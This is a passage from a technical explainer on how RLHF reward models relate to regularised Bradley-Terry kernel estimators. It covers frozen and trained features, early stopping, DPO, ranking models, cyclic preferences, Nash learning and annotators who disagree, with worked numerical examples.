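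The developers can repeat the last two stages with comparisons of the newest answers. The reward model is a fitted utility function, and its training has much in common with the kernel estimator.

| Kernel estimator | Reward model |
|---|---|
| Item | Prompt together with a response |
| Utility f | Reward r |
| Winner and loser | Preferred and rejected response to one prompt |
| Logistic loss of f(w) − f(l) | Logistic loss of r(w) − r(l) |
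| Functions generated by a fixed kernel | Functions that the network can compute |
| Penalty (λ/2)‖f‖² | Weight decay, early stopping or both |
| Iteration to the unique minimum | Often a single pass through the data |

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes reward-model training as logistic regression on reward differences. Whether this training matches the kernel estimator in other respects depends on how much of the network the developer trains.

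### Frozen features

To build a reward model, developers usually take a language model and replace its last layer, which predicts the next word, with a linear layer that has one output. The layers below turn the prompt and response into a vector of features φ, perhaps 4,096 of them. Suppose that the developer freezes those layers and trains only the last one, so that r(z) = θ · φ(z) for an item z. With uᵢ = φ(wᵢ) − φ(lᵢ), and with weight decay acting as a squared penalty, training minimises

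Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−θ · uᵢ)) + (λ/2)‖θ‖².

This is the regularised estimator for the kernel k(z, z') = φ(z) · φ(z'). Setting the gradient to zero gives

θ̂ = Σᵢ αᵢ (φ(wᵢ) − φ(lᵢ)), with αᵢ = (1 − pᵢ)/λ,

where pᵢ is again the fitted probability of the observed choice. The last layer is therefore a weighted sum of winner-minus-loser feature differences. Taking the inner product with φ(z) gives the reward of any response:

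r̂(z) = Σᵢ αᵢ (k(z, wᵢ) − k(z, lᵢ)).

That is the formula from the representer theorem, so the match is exact.

For example, take two features, λ = 1, and two comparisons with differences u₁ = (1, 0) and u₂ = (1, 1). The solution is θ̂ = (0.63, 0.29). The observed choices have fitted probabilities of 65% and 71%, and their weights are the probabilities of the opposite outcomes, 0.35 and 0.29. If two new responses differ only in the second feature, by one unit, the model predicts that the one with the higher value wins with probability 57%.

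The choice of training algorithm can still make the result differ from the regularised Bradley-Terry estimator. Weight decay is equivalent to a squared penalty under plain gradient descent, but not under AdamW, a common training algorithm. AdamW rescales each weight's gradient by a running measure of its size but leaves the decay unscaled, which amounts to a different penalty on each weight. With frozen features, an ordinary logistic regression solver avoids the problem. A constant term in the last layer does not affect the match, because it cancels in every reward difference.

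### Training the whole network

Developers usually train the lower layers too, so φ and its kernel change during training. In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) analyse frozen features but note that InstructGPT's reward model could also adjust φ.

To see how, let θ now stand for all the weights of the network. A small change Δ in the weights changes the reward of z by about Δ · ∇r(z), where ∇r(z) is the gradient with respect to the weights. These gradients act as features, and their inner product

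k_θ(z, z') = ∇r(z) · ∇r(z')

is the neural tangent kernel. A gradient step of size η on comparison i changes the reward of z by about

η(1 − pᵢ)(k_θ(z, wᵢ) − k_θ(z, lᵢ)).

Each step has the same form as a term in the kernel estimator, but the gradients depend on the weights, so the next step uses a slightly different kernel.

A very small network shows what this does. Let r(x) = a₁b₁x₁ + a₂b₂x₂, which has two layers and two input features. Its tangent kernel is

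(a₁² + b₁²)x₁x₁' + (a₂² + b₂²)x₂x₂'.

If all four weights start at 0.1, both features count equally. Suppose only the first feature predicts people's choices, and training raises a₁ and b₁ to 1 while leaving a₂ and b₂ at 0.1. The first feature now counts 100 times as much as the second. The network has learned which similarities matter, whereas a kernel estimator keeps the kernel the user chose.

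Weight decay also has a different effect here. When a coefficient is the product ab of two weights, its penalty (λ/2)(a² + b²) is at least λ|ab|, with equality when |a| = |b|. The smallest possible penalty for a reward β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ is therefore λ(|β₁| + |β₂|). This is the lasso penalty, which no RKHS norm produces and which tends to set weak coefficients to exactly zero.

The objective also stops being convex. With a single comparison in which the winner's only feature is one unit higher than the loser's, the reward difference is ab. For λ = 0.1, the objective has two minima of 0.33, at a = b = 1.48 and a = b = −1.48, and rises to 0.69 halfway between them, at a = b = 0. Both minima give the same reward here, but in a large network different starting weights can lead to rewards that disagree on new responses.

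The kernel stays nearly constant when the network is extremely wide and its weights are suitably scaled. The change in output is then spread over many weights, so each moves very little, and training approaches kernel regression with the tangent kernel at the starting weights. Theorists use this regime to extend results about kernels to networks. *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* cites a 2025 analysis by Verma and colleagues, whose regret bound for wide networks has order κd√n, where d is an effective dimension. But the feature learning in the small example does not occur in this regime.

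It is hard to say how closely a real reward model follows its starting kernel. Ouyang and colleagues' final model had 6 billion weights and trained on batches of 64 prompts, so one pass over 33,000 prompts made only about 520 updates. They used Adam, which moves each weight by at most about the learning rate per update. Their learning rate started at 0.000009, so no weight can have moved by more than about 0.005. Such small changes favour the kernel approximation, although billions of them can still add up to a large one.

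### Stopping early instead of adding a penalty

*Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard reward-model objective without a penalty. Chatbot data are often separable, so this objective often has no minimum. In practice, the reward stays finite because training stops.

With frozen features, stopping early resembles a penalty. Start at θ = 0 and take t gradient steps of size η. Near zero, each loss has curvature 1/4, so in a direction where the matrix Σᵢuᵢuᵢᵀ has eigenvalue μ, the weights cover a fraction

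1 − exp(−ηtμ/4)

of the distance to the minimum of the quadratic approximation. With a penalty and training to convergence, the fraction is (μ/4)/(μ/4 + λ). Setting λ = 1/(ηt) makes the two similar. In a weak direction, where μ/4 is a tenth of λ, they are 9.5% and 9.1%. They are 63% and 50% where μ/4 equals λ, and nearly 100% and 91% where it is ten times λ. Early stopping therefore shrinks the well-supported directions less.

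Ouyang and colleagues trained for one epoch (a single pass through the data). They found that changing the learning rate by up to 50% made little difference, but that training for several epochs quickly raised the validation loss. The formula λ = 1/(ηt) does not easily explain both findings. Halving the learning rate doubles the equivalent λ and adding a second epoch halves it, so one would expect effects of similar size. A likely explanation is that the network adapts its features to the responses it has seen, which a model with frozen features cannot do.

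### Regularisation in an early system

The use of this estimator in deep reinforcement learning goes back to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and picked the better clip in each pair. They could also declare a tie, which the loss treats as half a win for each clip, or say that they could not compare the clips, in which case the researchers discarded the pair. On eight robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 human comparisons nearly matched agents trained on the true reward. Results on seven Atari games with 5,500 comparisons were more mixed.

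The researchers regularised the reward network in several ways. They trained an ensemble, usually of three networks, each on a sample the size of the full set of comparisons, drawn from it with replacement. They then normalised each network's output and averaged the results. For each network they held out 1/e of the data, about 37%, which is the share that such a sample leaves out on average.

They also put a squared penalty on the network's weights and tuned it so that the loss on held-out data stayed 10% to 50% above the training loss. This rule depends only on the ratio of the two losses, whereas cross-validation selects the penalty with the lowest held-out loss. If the penalty is so strong that every prediction is 50%, both losses are 0.69 and their ratio is 1, which is below the target range, so under this rule the penalty must be weakened. For some tasks they also used dropout, which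 switches off random parts of the network during training.

Finally, Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, because a person's rate of careless errors does not fall to zero as the difference between the clips grows. The probability that the winner wins becomes

0.05 + 0.9 s(d),

where d is its lead. This changes how the model reacts to surprises. When the winner was 5 units behind, the plain logistic loss pushes the two rewards apart with a strength of 0.99, and the modified loss with a strength of 0.11. At 10 units behind, the figures are 1.00 and 0.001. The modified loss treats an extreme upset as a careless click and almost ignores it.

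However, the modified loss is not convex, even with a fixed kernel, so it may have several minimisers. A model that starts out assigning high probability to the wrong preference for a pair may also stay wrong, because the loss gives little weight to comparisons that contradict it.

### Rankings of several responses

Ouyang and colleagues asked contractors to rank 4 to 9 responses to each prompt, which yields 6 to 36 comparisons per prompt. When they shuffled all the comparisons into one dataset, the reward model overfitted within a single pass. A response that appears in eight comparisons can contribute to eight separate updates, which is much like training on it for eight epochs. They therefore put all the comparisons from one prompt into the same batch element and averaged their losses. This also saves a lot of computation, because the reward model runs once per response instead of once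 for every pair that contains it. Validation accuracy and log-loss both improved.

Batching would not change the kernel estimator, whose minimiser does not depend on the order of the data, but the averaging would. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the method, points out that without averaging, prompts with more responses would dominate the loss. If comparison i has weight cᵢ in the loss, its coefficient becomes αᵢ = cᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/λ. A ranking of 9 responses gives 36 comparisons, each with weight 1/36, so the whole ranking counts as much as a single comparison on another prompt.

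The weight of one comparison is probably too little for a ranking of 9 responses. Such a ranking can carry up to log₂(9!) bits, or about 18, while its 36 pairwise comparisons could carry 36 bits if they were independent. The right weight for the ranking lies somewhere between one comparison and 36.

The Plackett-Luce model avoids the choice by giving a probability to the ranking itself. It treats the ranking as a series of choices: the best response out of all K, then the best of those that remain, and so on. The probability of each choice is exp r for the chosen response, divided by the sum of exp r over the responses still available. With two responses, this is the Bradley-Terry model. For three equally good responses, each of the six rankings has probability 1/6. Splitting the ranking into three independent comparisons gives each ranking only 1/8, because the remaining 1/4 goes to circular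 results, which don't correspond to any ranking.

Zhu and colleagues prove that both approaches converge to the true reward under their assumptions, but the Plackett-Luce estimate has smaller variance in large samples. The Plackett-Luce loss is also convex in the rewards, so the penalised kernel version still has a unique minimiser.

### Comparisons of whole trajectories

Christiano and colleagues' contractors judged clips, but the agent needs a reward for every step. The model therefore makes the utility of a clip the sum of the rewards of its steps. If the reward f comes from the RKHS of a kernel k, and clips τ and τ' consist of steps z₁, z₂, ... and z₁', z₂', ..., the kernel between the clips is

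k_T(τ, τ') = Σₜ Σₛ k(zₜ, zₛ').

This follows because the clip's utility is the inner product of f with k(·, z₁) + k(·, z₂) + .... The kernel functions add over the steps, and the representer theorem gives

f̂ = Σᵢ αᵢ (Σₜ k(·, wᵢₜ) − Σₜ k(·, lᵢₜ)),

where wᵢₜ and lᵢₜ are the steps of the winning and losing clips. The fit assigns a reward to single steps that nobody has judged alone.

How the estimator divides credit among the states in a clip depends on the kernel. Suppose that the winning clip passes through states A and B, the losing clip passes through C and D, no state resembles another, and λ = 1. The estimator then gives A and B a reward of 0.26 each and C and D a reward of −0.26 each. Even if only A was good and B was a mistake, the penalty favours an even split until other clips distinguish them. Christiano and colleagues found that people's judgements of longer clips were more informative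 per clip but less so per frame.

Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025), in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, add a penalty on how quickly the reward changes along a trajectory. They report that it makes the reward easier for an agent to learn from. Unlike the RKHS norm, this penalty restricts the reward only along the trajectories in the data. If it uses differences in reward between successive steps, it depends on f at finitely many points, so a kernel version can include it alongside the RKHS norm. The solution then needs a separate weight for each step.

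People may not judge a clip by the sum of its rewards alone. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) fitted 1,812 human judgements with separate weights for the total reward in the clip and for the values of its first and last states, where a state's value is the most reward an agent can expect from there on. The average weights were 0.34 for the total reward, 0.32 for the last state and −0.18 for the first, so where a clip ended counted almost as much as what happened in it. A kernel model cannot easily copy this behaviour, because a state's value depends on the best policy, which depends on the unknown reward. The difference in utility is then no longer linear in f.

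Pavlovic, Vakili and Zhao (2026), in *Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback*, prove in a paper from May 2026 that an agent can learn from such comparisons with a kernel. An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a model in which each action yields a reward and leads to a new state with some probability. In each of K episodes, the agent runs two policies from the same starting state for H steps and learns only which trajectory the judge preferred. The algorithm, PROSTO, works as follows:

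1. It estimates the reward with the regularised estimator, using the kernel differences summed over steps. The penalty is τ times the squared norm, so λ = 2τ.
2. It adds random noise to the reward, drawn from a Gaussian process that varies most where the data are thin. A fixed bonus for unexplored trajectories would not work, because the agent cannot know in advance which trajectory it will follow.
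3. It estimates the value of future states by kernel ridge regression and picks the actions with the highest estimated total.
4. It repeats this with fresh noise for the second policy.

The regret is the average shortfall of the two policies from the best one, summed over the K episodes. For every Matérn kernel, it grows more slowly than K, so the shortfall per episode tends to zero. Pavlovic and colleagues describe this as the first such result for comparisons in kernel MDPs. They leave open whether the rate is the best possible. The computing time is polynomial in K.

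The bound on the average shortfall shrinks very slowly, though. With ν = 5/2 and two features, it shrinks as K^(−0.20), so halving it takes about 33 times as many episodes. With 32 features, halving it takes more than 10⁶¹ times as many. The bound also contains κ, which exceeds 22,000 for episodes of only 10 steps with rewards between 0 and 1.

The theorem's penalty is impractical too. For two features, 10 steps and 1,000 episodes, the formula for τ gives a λ of about 3.7 million. At that value, every predicted probability lies within two percentage points of 50%, however consistent the judges are. The theorem shows that one bit per episode is enough in the long run, but anyone using the estimator should tune λ on held-out comparisons.

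### How fast a reward model learns

Zhu and colleagues give a simpler guarantee for responses to single prompts. They assume that the features are fixed, that the reward is linear in d features and that the Bradley-Terry model holds. With probability at least 1 − δ, the maximum-likelihood weights θ̂ then satisfy

‖θ̂ − θ*‖_Σ ≤ C √((d + log(1/δ))/n),

where θ* is the true weight vector and Σ is the average of uᵢuᵢᵀ over the n comparisons. The constant C hides the effect of lopsided choices. The squared distance on the left is the average squared error in the predicted reward differences, taken over the pairs in the data. With 4,096 features and 100,000 comparisons, the square root is about 0.20, and halving it requires four times the data.

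The guarantee covers only the kinds of pairs that the data contain. If the two responses to a prompt are always in the same language, no uᵢ has a component along a feature that records only the language, so the bound allows any error in that feature's weight. Zhu and colleagues show that a policy that picks the response with the highest fitted reward can fail for this reason, while a pessimistic policy, which discounts poorly covered responses, does not.

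Their assumptions also require the weights to sum to zero so that they are identifiable. This constraint makes sense when each item has its own indicator feature, because adding a constant to every weight then changes no prediction. With general features, it unnecessarily excludes some reward functions. Adding a constant feature removes the restriction, because its weight can take whatever value makes the sum zero without affecting any comparison.

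Sun and Shen (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, prove a convergence rate for deep networks that take a language model's embeddings as input. They also argue that a reward model often needs only to put responses in the right order, which leads them to a simpler method. They train an ordinary classifier to label preferred responses 1 and rejected ones 0, and use its score as the reward. If the classifier labels both responses in a pair correctly, it also orders them correctly, so there are never more misordered pairs than misclassified responses.

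The classifier's scores do not have the same meaning as Bradley-Terry rewards. Suppose people compare only responses A and B, and A wins 73% of the time. The Bradley-Terry difference is 1. In the classifier's training data, A has the label 1 in 73% of cases and B in 27%, so without a penalty the classifier gives them scores of 1 and −1, a difference of 2. The order is right, which is enough to choose the best of several responses. But the last stage of RLHF balances reward against a penalty for leaving the original model, and doubling every reward has the same effect as halving that penalty. A response's classifier score also depends on which responses it was compared with, because a good response compared only with excellent ones usually loses and so gets a low score.

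Sun and Shen compared these approaches in more than 12,000 experimental setups, with 6 language models and 2 datasets. They varied the number and quality of the annotations and how they paired the responses.

### Error bars for reward models

With frozen features, the Laplace approximation works as before, with the feature differences uᵢ in place of the functions gᵢ. With 4,096 features, the curvature matrix H takes up 134 MB in double precision, regardless of the number of comparisons. In the example with two features, the responses that differ only in the second feature have an estimated reward difference of 0.29 with a standard deviation of 0.92, so the probability that the response with the higher estimate is really better is only about 62%. Practitioners call this a last-layer Bayesian reward model. It treats the features as known, so it doesn't account for any error in them.

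When the whole network is trainable, the usual substitute is an ensemble. *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022) gives each network a different random last layer and fine-tunes all its layers. For each network, it randomly assigns every comparison a weight of 0 or 2 with equal probability. These weights have mean 1 and variance 1, so for a well-behaved estimator the ensemble has about the same spread as networks fitted to fresh samples of the same size.

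Smaller changes to the training data give error bars that are too narrow. *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) trained five small reward models for one epoch each, on random 90% subsets of 144,720 comparisons from Anthropic. The ensemble predicted 66% of test choices correctly, and the standard deviation of its members' predicted probabilities averaged 3.9 percentage points. For a well-behaved estimator, leaving out a random tenth of the data produces only a third of the true sampling error. If the subsets were the only source of disagreement, the true sampling error would be about 12 points.

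Christiano and colleagues used disagreement within the ensemble to choose which clips to show next. They called this a crude approximation, and in some tasks it did worse than choosing at random. Networks that start from the same pretrained model may also share its weaknesses and give the same wrong answer.

A Gaussian kernel on frozen embeddings lies between a linear last layer and a fully trained network. It allows curved rewards and still has a unique minimiser and a Laplace error bar. Kayal and colleagues' Yelp test used this combination but did not compare it with a fully trained network, so it does not show how much accuracy is lost by freezing the embeddings. InstructGPT's 33,000 prompts, with 4 to 9 responses each, would give between 132,000 and 297,000 items. That is too many for an exact fit on ordinary hardware but manageable with Nyström features.

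A developer can compare the two approaches by holding out whole prompts and computing each model's log-loss on them. Disagreement between people limits the accuracy of both. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, so the highest possible accuracy in predicting a single judgement is between 73% and 84%.

### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, applies the Bradley-Terry likelihood to the chatbot itself and needs no separate reward model. Let π(y|x) be the probability that the chatbot gives response y to prompt x, and π₀ the same probability before this training. In the last stage of RLHF, the policy that maximises the average reward minus β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence from π₀ is

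π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) + β log Z(x). The last term is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula. DPO therefore minimises the usual logistic loss with

f(x, y) = β log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x))

as the utility, and trains the chatbot's weights directly.

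The number β sets the scale of this utility. If β = 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the preferred response and halves that of the rejected one, the utility difference is 0.1 × log 4 = 0.14, and the model gives the preferred response a 53% chance of winning. To reach 73%, the ratio between the two probabilities would have to change by a factor of 22,000. Unlike λ, however, β does not act as a penalty. When the data are separable, nothing in the loss stops the utility difference from growing, so the length of training matters, as it does for a reward model.

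Chittepu and colleagues extend both methods by asking which of two preferences is stronger. If people prefer A to B more strongly than C to D, then r(A) − r(B) should exceed r(C) − r(D). The two pairs can come from different prompts, so the answers give information about the relative size of differences, which ordinary comparisons reveal only through the noise in people's choices. The loss uses the smaller difference as a margin that the larger one has to exceed. For the kernel estimator, this would add the function gᵢ − gⱼ for two comparisons i and j, and the representer theorem would still hold.

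They tested a DPO version on a language model with 3 billion weights and data with known scores. When each preference appeared equally often as the stronger one, the method's accuracy on the test choices was about 8 percentage points higher than the best baseline's. When they drew the pairs of preferences at random, accuracy was lower, but the fitted differences followed the true ones more closely. They derived the labels from the known scores, so the result does not show how reliably people can answer such questions.

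### Use in 2026

Researchers in 2026 still treat the Bradley-Terry model as the default for learning from comparisons. In a paper at a leading machine learning conference that year, Pukdee and colleagues call it the predominant approach. *From Approximation to Emergence*, from July 2026, also bases its account of reward models on Bradley-Terry, but advises reading it as a local approximation to a more complex process. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* treats it as a special case of a more general model in which response quality is uncertain. None of these works counts how many deployed systems use a Bradley-Terry reward model.

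Developers can also get rewards from a generative judge, which is a language model that writes an assessment of a response before giving a verdict. Verifiable rewards come from a program that checks the response, for example by running code or comparing a number with the known answer. When such a check exists, developers don't need to infer the reward from preferences, but comparisons remain useful for qualities that no program can check, such as tone or clarity. They can also combine these methods by fitting a Bradley-Terry model to winners and losers chosen by a judge or checker.

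## When the fitted utility misleads

The estimator returns a utility function for any set of comparisons, even when no utility function can describe the choices or when the people choosing want different things. It also assigns utilities to responses unlike any that people have judged. Its output doesn't indicate when any of these problems is present.

### Circular preferences

Suppose that A beat B, B beat C and C beat A, once each. The winners' leads are f(A) − f(B), f(B) − f(C) and f(C) − f(A), which add up to zero. Because the logistic loss is convex, the average of the three losses is at least the loss at the average lead, which is log 2. Therefore

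J(f) ≥ 3 log 2 + (λ/2)‖f‖².

The function f = 0 has J equal to 3 log 2, and every other function has a positive norm and so a higher J. So the fitted utility is zero everywhere, and every predicted probability is 50%. The proof does not depend on the kernel, so the result holds for every kernel.

More data with the same cycle do not help. If each favourite wins 90 of 100 comparisons, the loss for each pair is the same convex function of the favourite's lead, and the leads add up to zero, so f = 0 remains the minimiser. The model therefore predicts 50% for every pair, with a log-loss of 0.693 per comparison, while predicting a 90% chance of winning for each favourite would give 0.325.

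More comparisons shrink the error bars around the wrong value. Suppose no restaurant resembles another and λ = 1. After one comparison of each pair, the Laplace standard deviation of f(A) − f(B) is 1.07. After 100 of each, it is 0.16, and the 95% interval for A's chance of beating B runs from 42% to 58%, although the true chance is 90%. Repeated judgements would reveal the problem, because two judgements of the same pair agree 82% of the time, while the model predicts 50%.

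Choices can also depart from the model without forming a cycle. Suppose A beats B with log-odds of 2, B beats C with log-odds of 2, and A beats C with log-odds of only 1. The order is consistent, but a single utility would require log-odds of 4 for A over C. *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (2026) splits such log-odds into a linear part, which comes from a utility, and a cyclic part. Here the least-squares utilities are 1, 0 and −1, and the cyclic part adds 1 to each of A over B, B over C and C over A. The linear part gives A an 88% chance against C, but the true figure is 73%. The order becomes circular only when the cyclic part is large enough to reverse a preference in the linear part.

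### How often preferences cycle

The classic evidence for cyclic preferences comes from Amos Tversky's *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969). He offered people pairs of gambles from a series in which the chance of winning fell slightly and the prize rose slightly at each step. Many chose the larger prize when the gambles were neighbours in the series, but chose the better chance when comparing the two extremes, where the difference in chances was easy to see. Their preferences therefore formed a cycle. But Tversky had selected eight of his 18 volunteers because a pilot suggested that they might behave this way. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober argued in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011) that most such data fit a person whose preferences are transitive at any moment but vary over time.

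A group can have circular preferences even if none of its members does. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) gives the standard example, in which one rater ranks three options a, b, c, another ranks them b, c, a, and a third ranks them c, a, b. Two of the three prefer a to b, two prefer b to c, and two prefer c to a. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that, apart from ties, a reward model can reproduce the majority's choices if and only if they contain no cycle. It also proves that, with at least three labellers, the probability of a cycle quickly approaches 1 as the number of responses grows.

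That second result assumes that the labellers' rankings are quite random, and real judges may agree more. With only three responses and three labellers ranking at random, a cycle occurs 5.6% of the time. In *TASTE* (2026), professional designers judged AI-generated designs on nine criteria. Random rankings would have produced cycles in 21.1% of cases. The observed rates were at or below this on all nine criteria, and significantly below it on four. Opposing factions would have raised the rates, so the most likely explanation is that the designers weakly shared an order, with a lot of individual noise.

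For chatbot answers, most published rates of cyclic preferences are for language models acting as judges. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* reports cycles in 10.8% of cases for a small Llama 3 model. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) reports a rate of only 2.0% in one set of GPT-4o labels, and notes that nobody had compiled a dataset of circular human preferences.

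Noise alone can produce rates like these. If three answers are equally good, each comparison is a coin toss and 25% of triples are cyclic. If the Bradley-Terry model holds exactly, the rate is 12.7% for answers spaced 1 unit apart and 2.8% for answers spaced 2 units apart. A rate of 11% is therefore no evidence against the model unless the answers differ clearly in quality. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) derives the baseline for n equally spaced items. Nearly all chance cycles involve close neighbours, so their number grows in proportion to n, while the number of triples grows as n³. In a tournament with hundreds of such items, even a small percentage of cycles is suspicious.

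Cycles can also be concentrated in a few hard cases. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026), model judges compared summaries of 30 documents, and the median document had no cycles. A few documents, mostly ones whose summaries differed subtly, produced nearly all of them. Ranking the summaries to contradict as few judgements as possible did not reliably match human ratings better than ranking them by number of wins.

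A developer who thinks the cycles are mistakes can keep the utility model. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024) treats inconsistent choices as errors around one utility, and its posterior exists however contradictory the choices are. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) looks for cycles among similar prompts and responses, then corrects or down-weights the labels that contradict a trusted reward model. Its pipeline combines people, language models and retrieval, and the resulting labels agreed with a reference 93% of the time on objective questions and 84% on subjective ones, compared with 81% and 76% for human labels alone. The correction takes little effort, but if a cycle comes from three groups of people with different tastes, the correction deletes one group's opinion.

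### A kernel that can fit cycles

Chau, González and Sejdinovic (2020), in *Learning Inconsistent Preferences with Gaussian Processes*, replace the utility difference with a general function g(x, x'), and model the probability that x beats x' as s(g(x, x')). The two possible outcomes must have probabilities that add up to 1, so g must be skew-symmetric, meaning that g(x, x') = −g(x', x). Their kernel on pairs guarantees this:

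k_E((x, x'), (z, z')) = k(x, z)k(x', z') − k(x, z')k(x', z).

The kernel k_E multiplies similarities where the difference kernel k_D adds them. Two pairs count as similar only if both their first items and their second items are alike. The fitting method is still kernel logistic regression, with k_E in place of k_D. Earlier work by Pahikkala and colleagues and by Waegeman and colleagues introduced k_E. Chau and colleagues used it in a Gaussian process and proved that, if k is rich enough, functions built from k_E can approximate any continuous skew-symmetric function that tends to zero at infinity.

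The table below shows a drawback of the added flexibility, using λ = 1 and three restaurants that do not resemble one another. The first column gives the prediction for A against C after A beat B and B beat C. The second gives the fitted probability of each result when C also beat A.

| Kernel | A beats C, from two results | Each result in the cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Difference kernel | 69% | 50% |
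| Skew-symmetric kernel | 50% | 60% |
| Sum of the two | 66% | 60% |

The skew-symmetric kernel fits the cycle, and with λ = 0.1 the 60% becomes 84%. But the other two results don't affect its prediction for A and C, because the kernel doesn't require preferences to be transitive. Adding the two kernels keeps most of the transitive inference and still allows cycles, so the sum is a sensible choice when cycles are possible but uncommon.

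Chau and colleagues tested their kernel on simulated contests and four real datasets. In the simulations, the kernel was more accurate on average than the utility model, except when the comparisons were sparse and a single utility explained them. The table gives the accuracy on held-out comparisons for the real data, averaged over 20 random splits.

| Data | Skew-symmetric kernel | Utility, Gaussian kernel | Logistic regression |
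|---|---|---|---|
| Fights between chameleons | 78% | 51% | 71% |
| Fights between flat lizards | 83% | 80% | 77% |
| American football games | 59% | 51% | 65% |
| Citations between papers | 74% | 66% | 62% |

Chau and colleagues conclude that violations of a single ranking are everywhere in real preference data. Their logistic regression results, in the last column, weaken that conclusion. The regression uses the features of both items and is given every comparison in both orders. By symmetry, the weights on the second item must be the negatives of those on the first, so this is a Bradley-Terry model with a linear utility. It was the best method on the football data and far better than the Gaussian-kernel utility on the chameleon data. Part of the gap between the first two columns must therefore come from something other than cycles, such as a poorly suited kernel. Also, none of the four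 datasets records human preferences.

Fitting g also takes more computation than fitting a utility, because g has one weight per compared pair instead of one per item. For 100,000 comparisons of different pairs among 10,000 restaurants, the kernel matrix takes 80 GB instead of 800 MB. The result is a table of which restaurant beats which, with no score for each restaurant, so anyone who wants a ranking must still decide how to get one from the table.

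The fitted values of g can show why no single ranking works. If the items fall into L groups, and people can rank items within a group but not across groups, the matrix of g values has rank 2L. Chau and colleagues recover the groups by clustering the items on the matrix's leading singular vectors. In their simulations, this worked better than clustering the raw results, except when nearly all pairs had been compared.

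### Choosing without a utility

A policy can be good even if no single response is best. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, train a preference model that takes two responses and predicts which one people will prefer. They then look for the policy π that solves

max over π, min over π', of P(a response from π beats a response from π').

Consider a game in which two policies each produce a response and the preferred response wins. Because the game is symmetric, the Nash equilibrium policy wins at least half the time against any opponent.

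Suppose that A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 60% and C beats A 70%. With equal numbers of comparisons, the Bradley-Terry model ranks A first because A has the most wins. The equilibrium gives A a probability of only 14%, compared with 29% for B and 57% for C. Each restaurant's share is proportional to how far the win rate between the other two is from 50%. A's share is small because its large win over B doesn't help it against C.

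Munos and colleagues compute the equilibrium with an algorithm called Nash-MD. They add a penalty of strength τ for moving away from a reference policy, which also makes the equilibrium unique. Each step works as follows:

1. Mix the current policy with the reference policy by taking a weighted geometric average of their probabilities.
2. Estimate each response's chance of beating a response drawn from this mixture.
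3. Multiply the mixture's probability for each response by exp(η × that chance), where η is the step size, and rescale so that the probabilities sum to 1.

After T steps with suitable step sizes, the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the equilibrium and the current policy is at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)). With τ = 0.1, the theorem guarantees a divergence below 0.1 after about 8,000 steps. The final policy itself converges, so there is no need to store and average earlier policies, which many methods for solving games require.

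In a test on text summaries, with a large language model as the judge, the best Nash-MD policy beat a policy from ordinary RLHF in 59.8% of comparisons. A policy trained only to beat the starting model beat it in 94.3% of comparisons, but beat the RLHF policy in only 14.8%. Munos and colleagues do not claim that their approach is better, since the two pipelines used different learned models of preference.

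*Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) extends the idea by adapting a standard method for solving games to the same problem, and *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) applies the approach to diffusion models that generate images. One practical obstacle is that a model of pairs must compare every response with every other, so ranking 100 responses takes 4,950 comparisons.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, avoid most of this work. Their network gives each response y a reward r(y) and a vector v(y), and predicts log-odds of

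r(y) − r(y') + v(y)ᵀWv(y'),

where W is a fixed skew-symmetric matrix. The first part is the Bradley-Terry model and the second can represent cycles, so the design resembles the sum of the two kernels above. It needs one pass of the network per response.

An earlier model by Zhang and colleagues had only the second term, without the reward term. With two-dimensional vectors, the second term is proportional to the sine of the angle between them, so each response beats those whose vectors lie within the next half-turn. The vectors of the responses in a cycle surround the origin, so no response can beat all of them. More dimensions allow a clear winner over some cycles, but Huang and colleagues prove that no fixed number of dimensions is enough for every cycle. Adding the reward term solves this because a response with a high enough r(y) beats all the others.

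On RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, the combined model was a modest 1.23 percentage points more accurate than its baselines in one configuration with a 2-billion-weight network. The largest improvements came in the ties category, where several answers are equally acceptable, which suggests that cycles may not be the main source of the improvement.

### Annotators who want different things

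Suppose that 60% of readers prefer A to B by 2 units and 40% prefer B to A by 6. The first group chooses A 88% of the time and the second 0.2%, so A wins

0.6 × 0.881 + 0.4 × 0.002 = 53%

of all comparisons. The pooled model gives A a lead of 0.12. Average utility favours B by 0.4 × 6 − 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. The two disagree because the logistic curve flattens out. A reader who prefers B by 6 units already chooses it almost every time, so a preference of 60 units would hardly change the record.

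No analysis of these pooled choices can recover the average, because a population in which everybody prefers A by 0.12 would produce the same 53%, and its average favours A. Asking each reader twice would distinguish the two populations, because people repeat their choice 87% of the time in the divided one and 50% in the uniform one.

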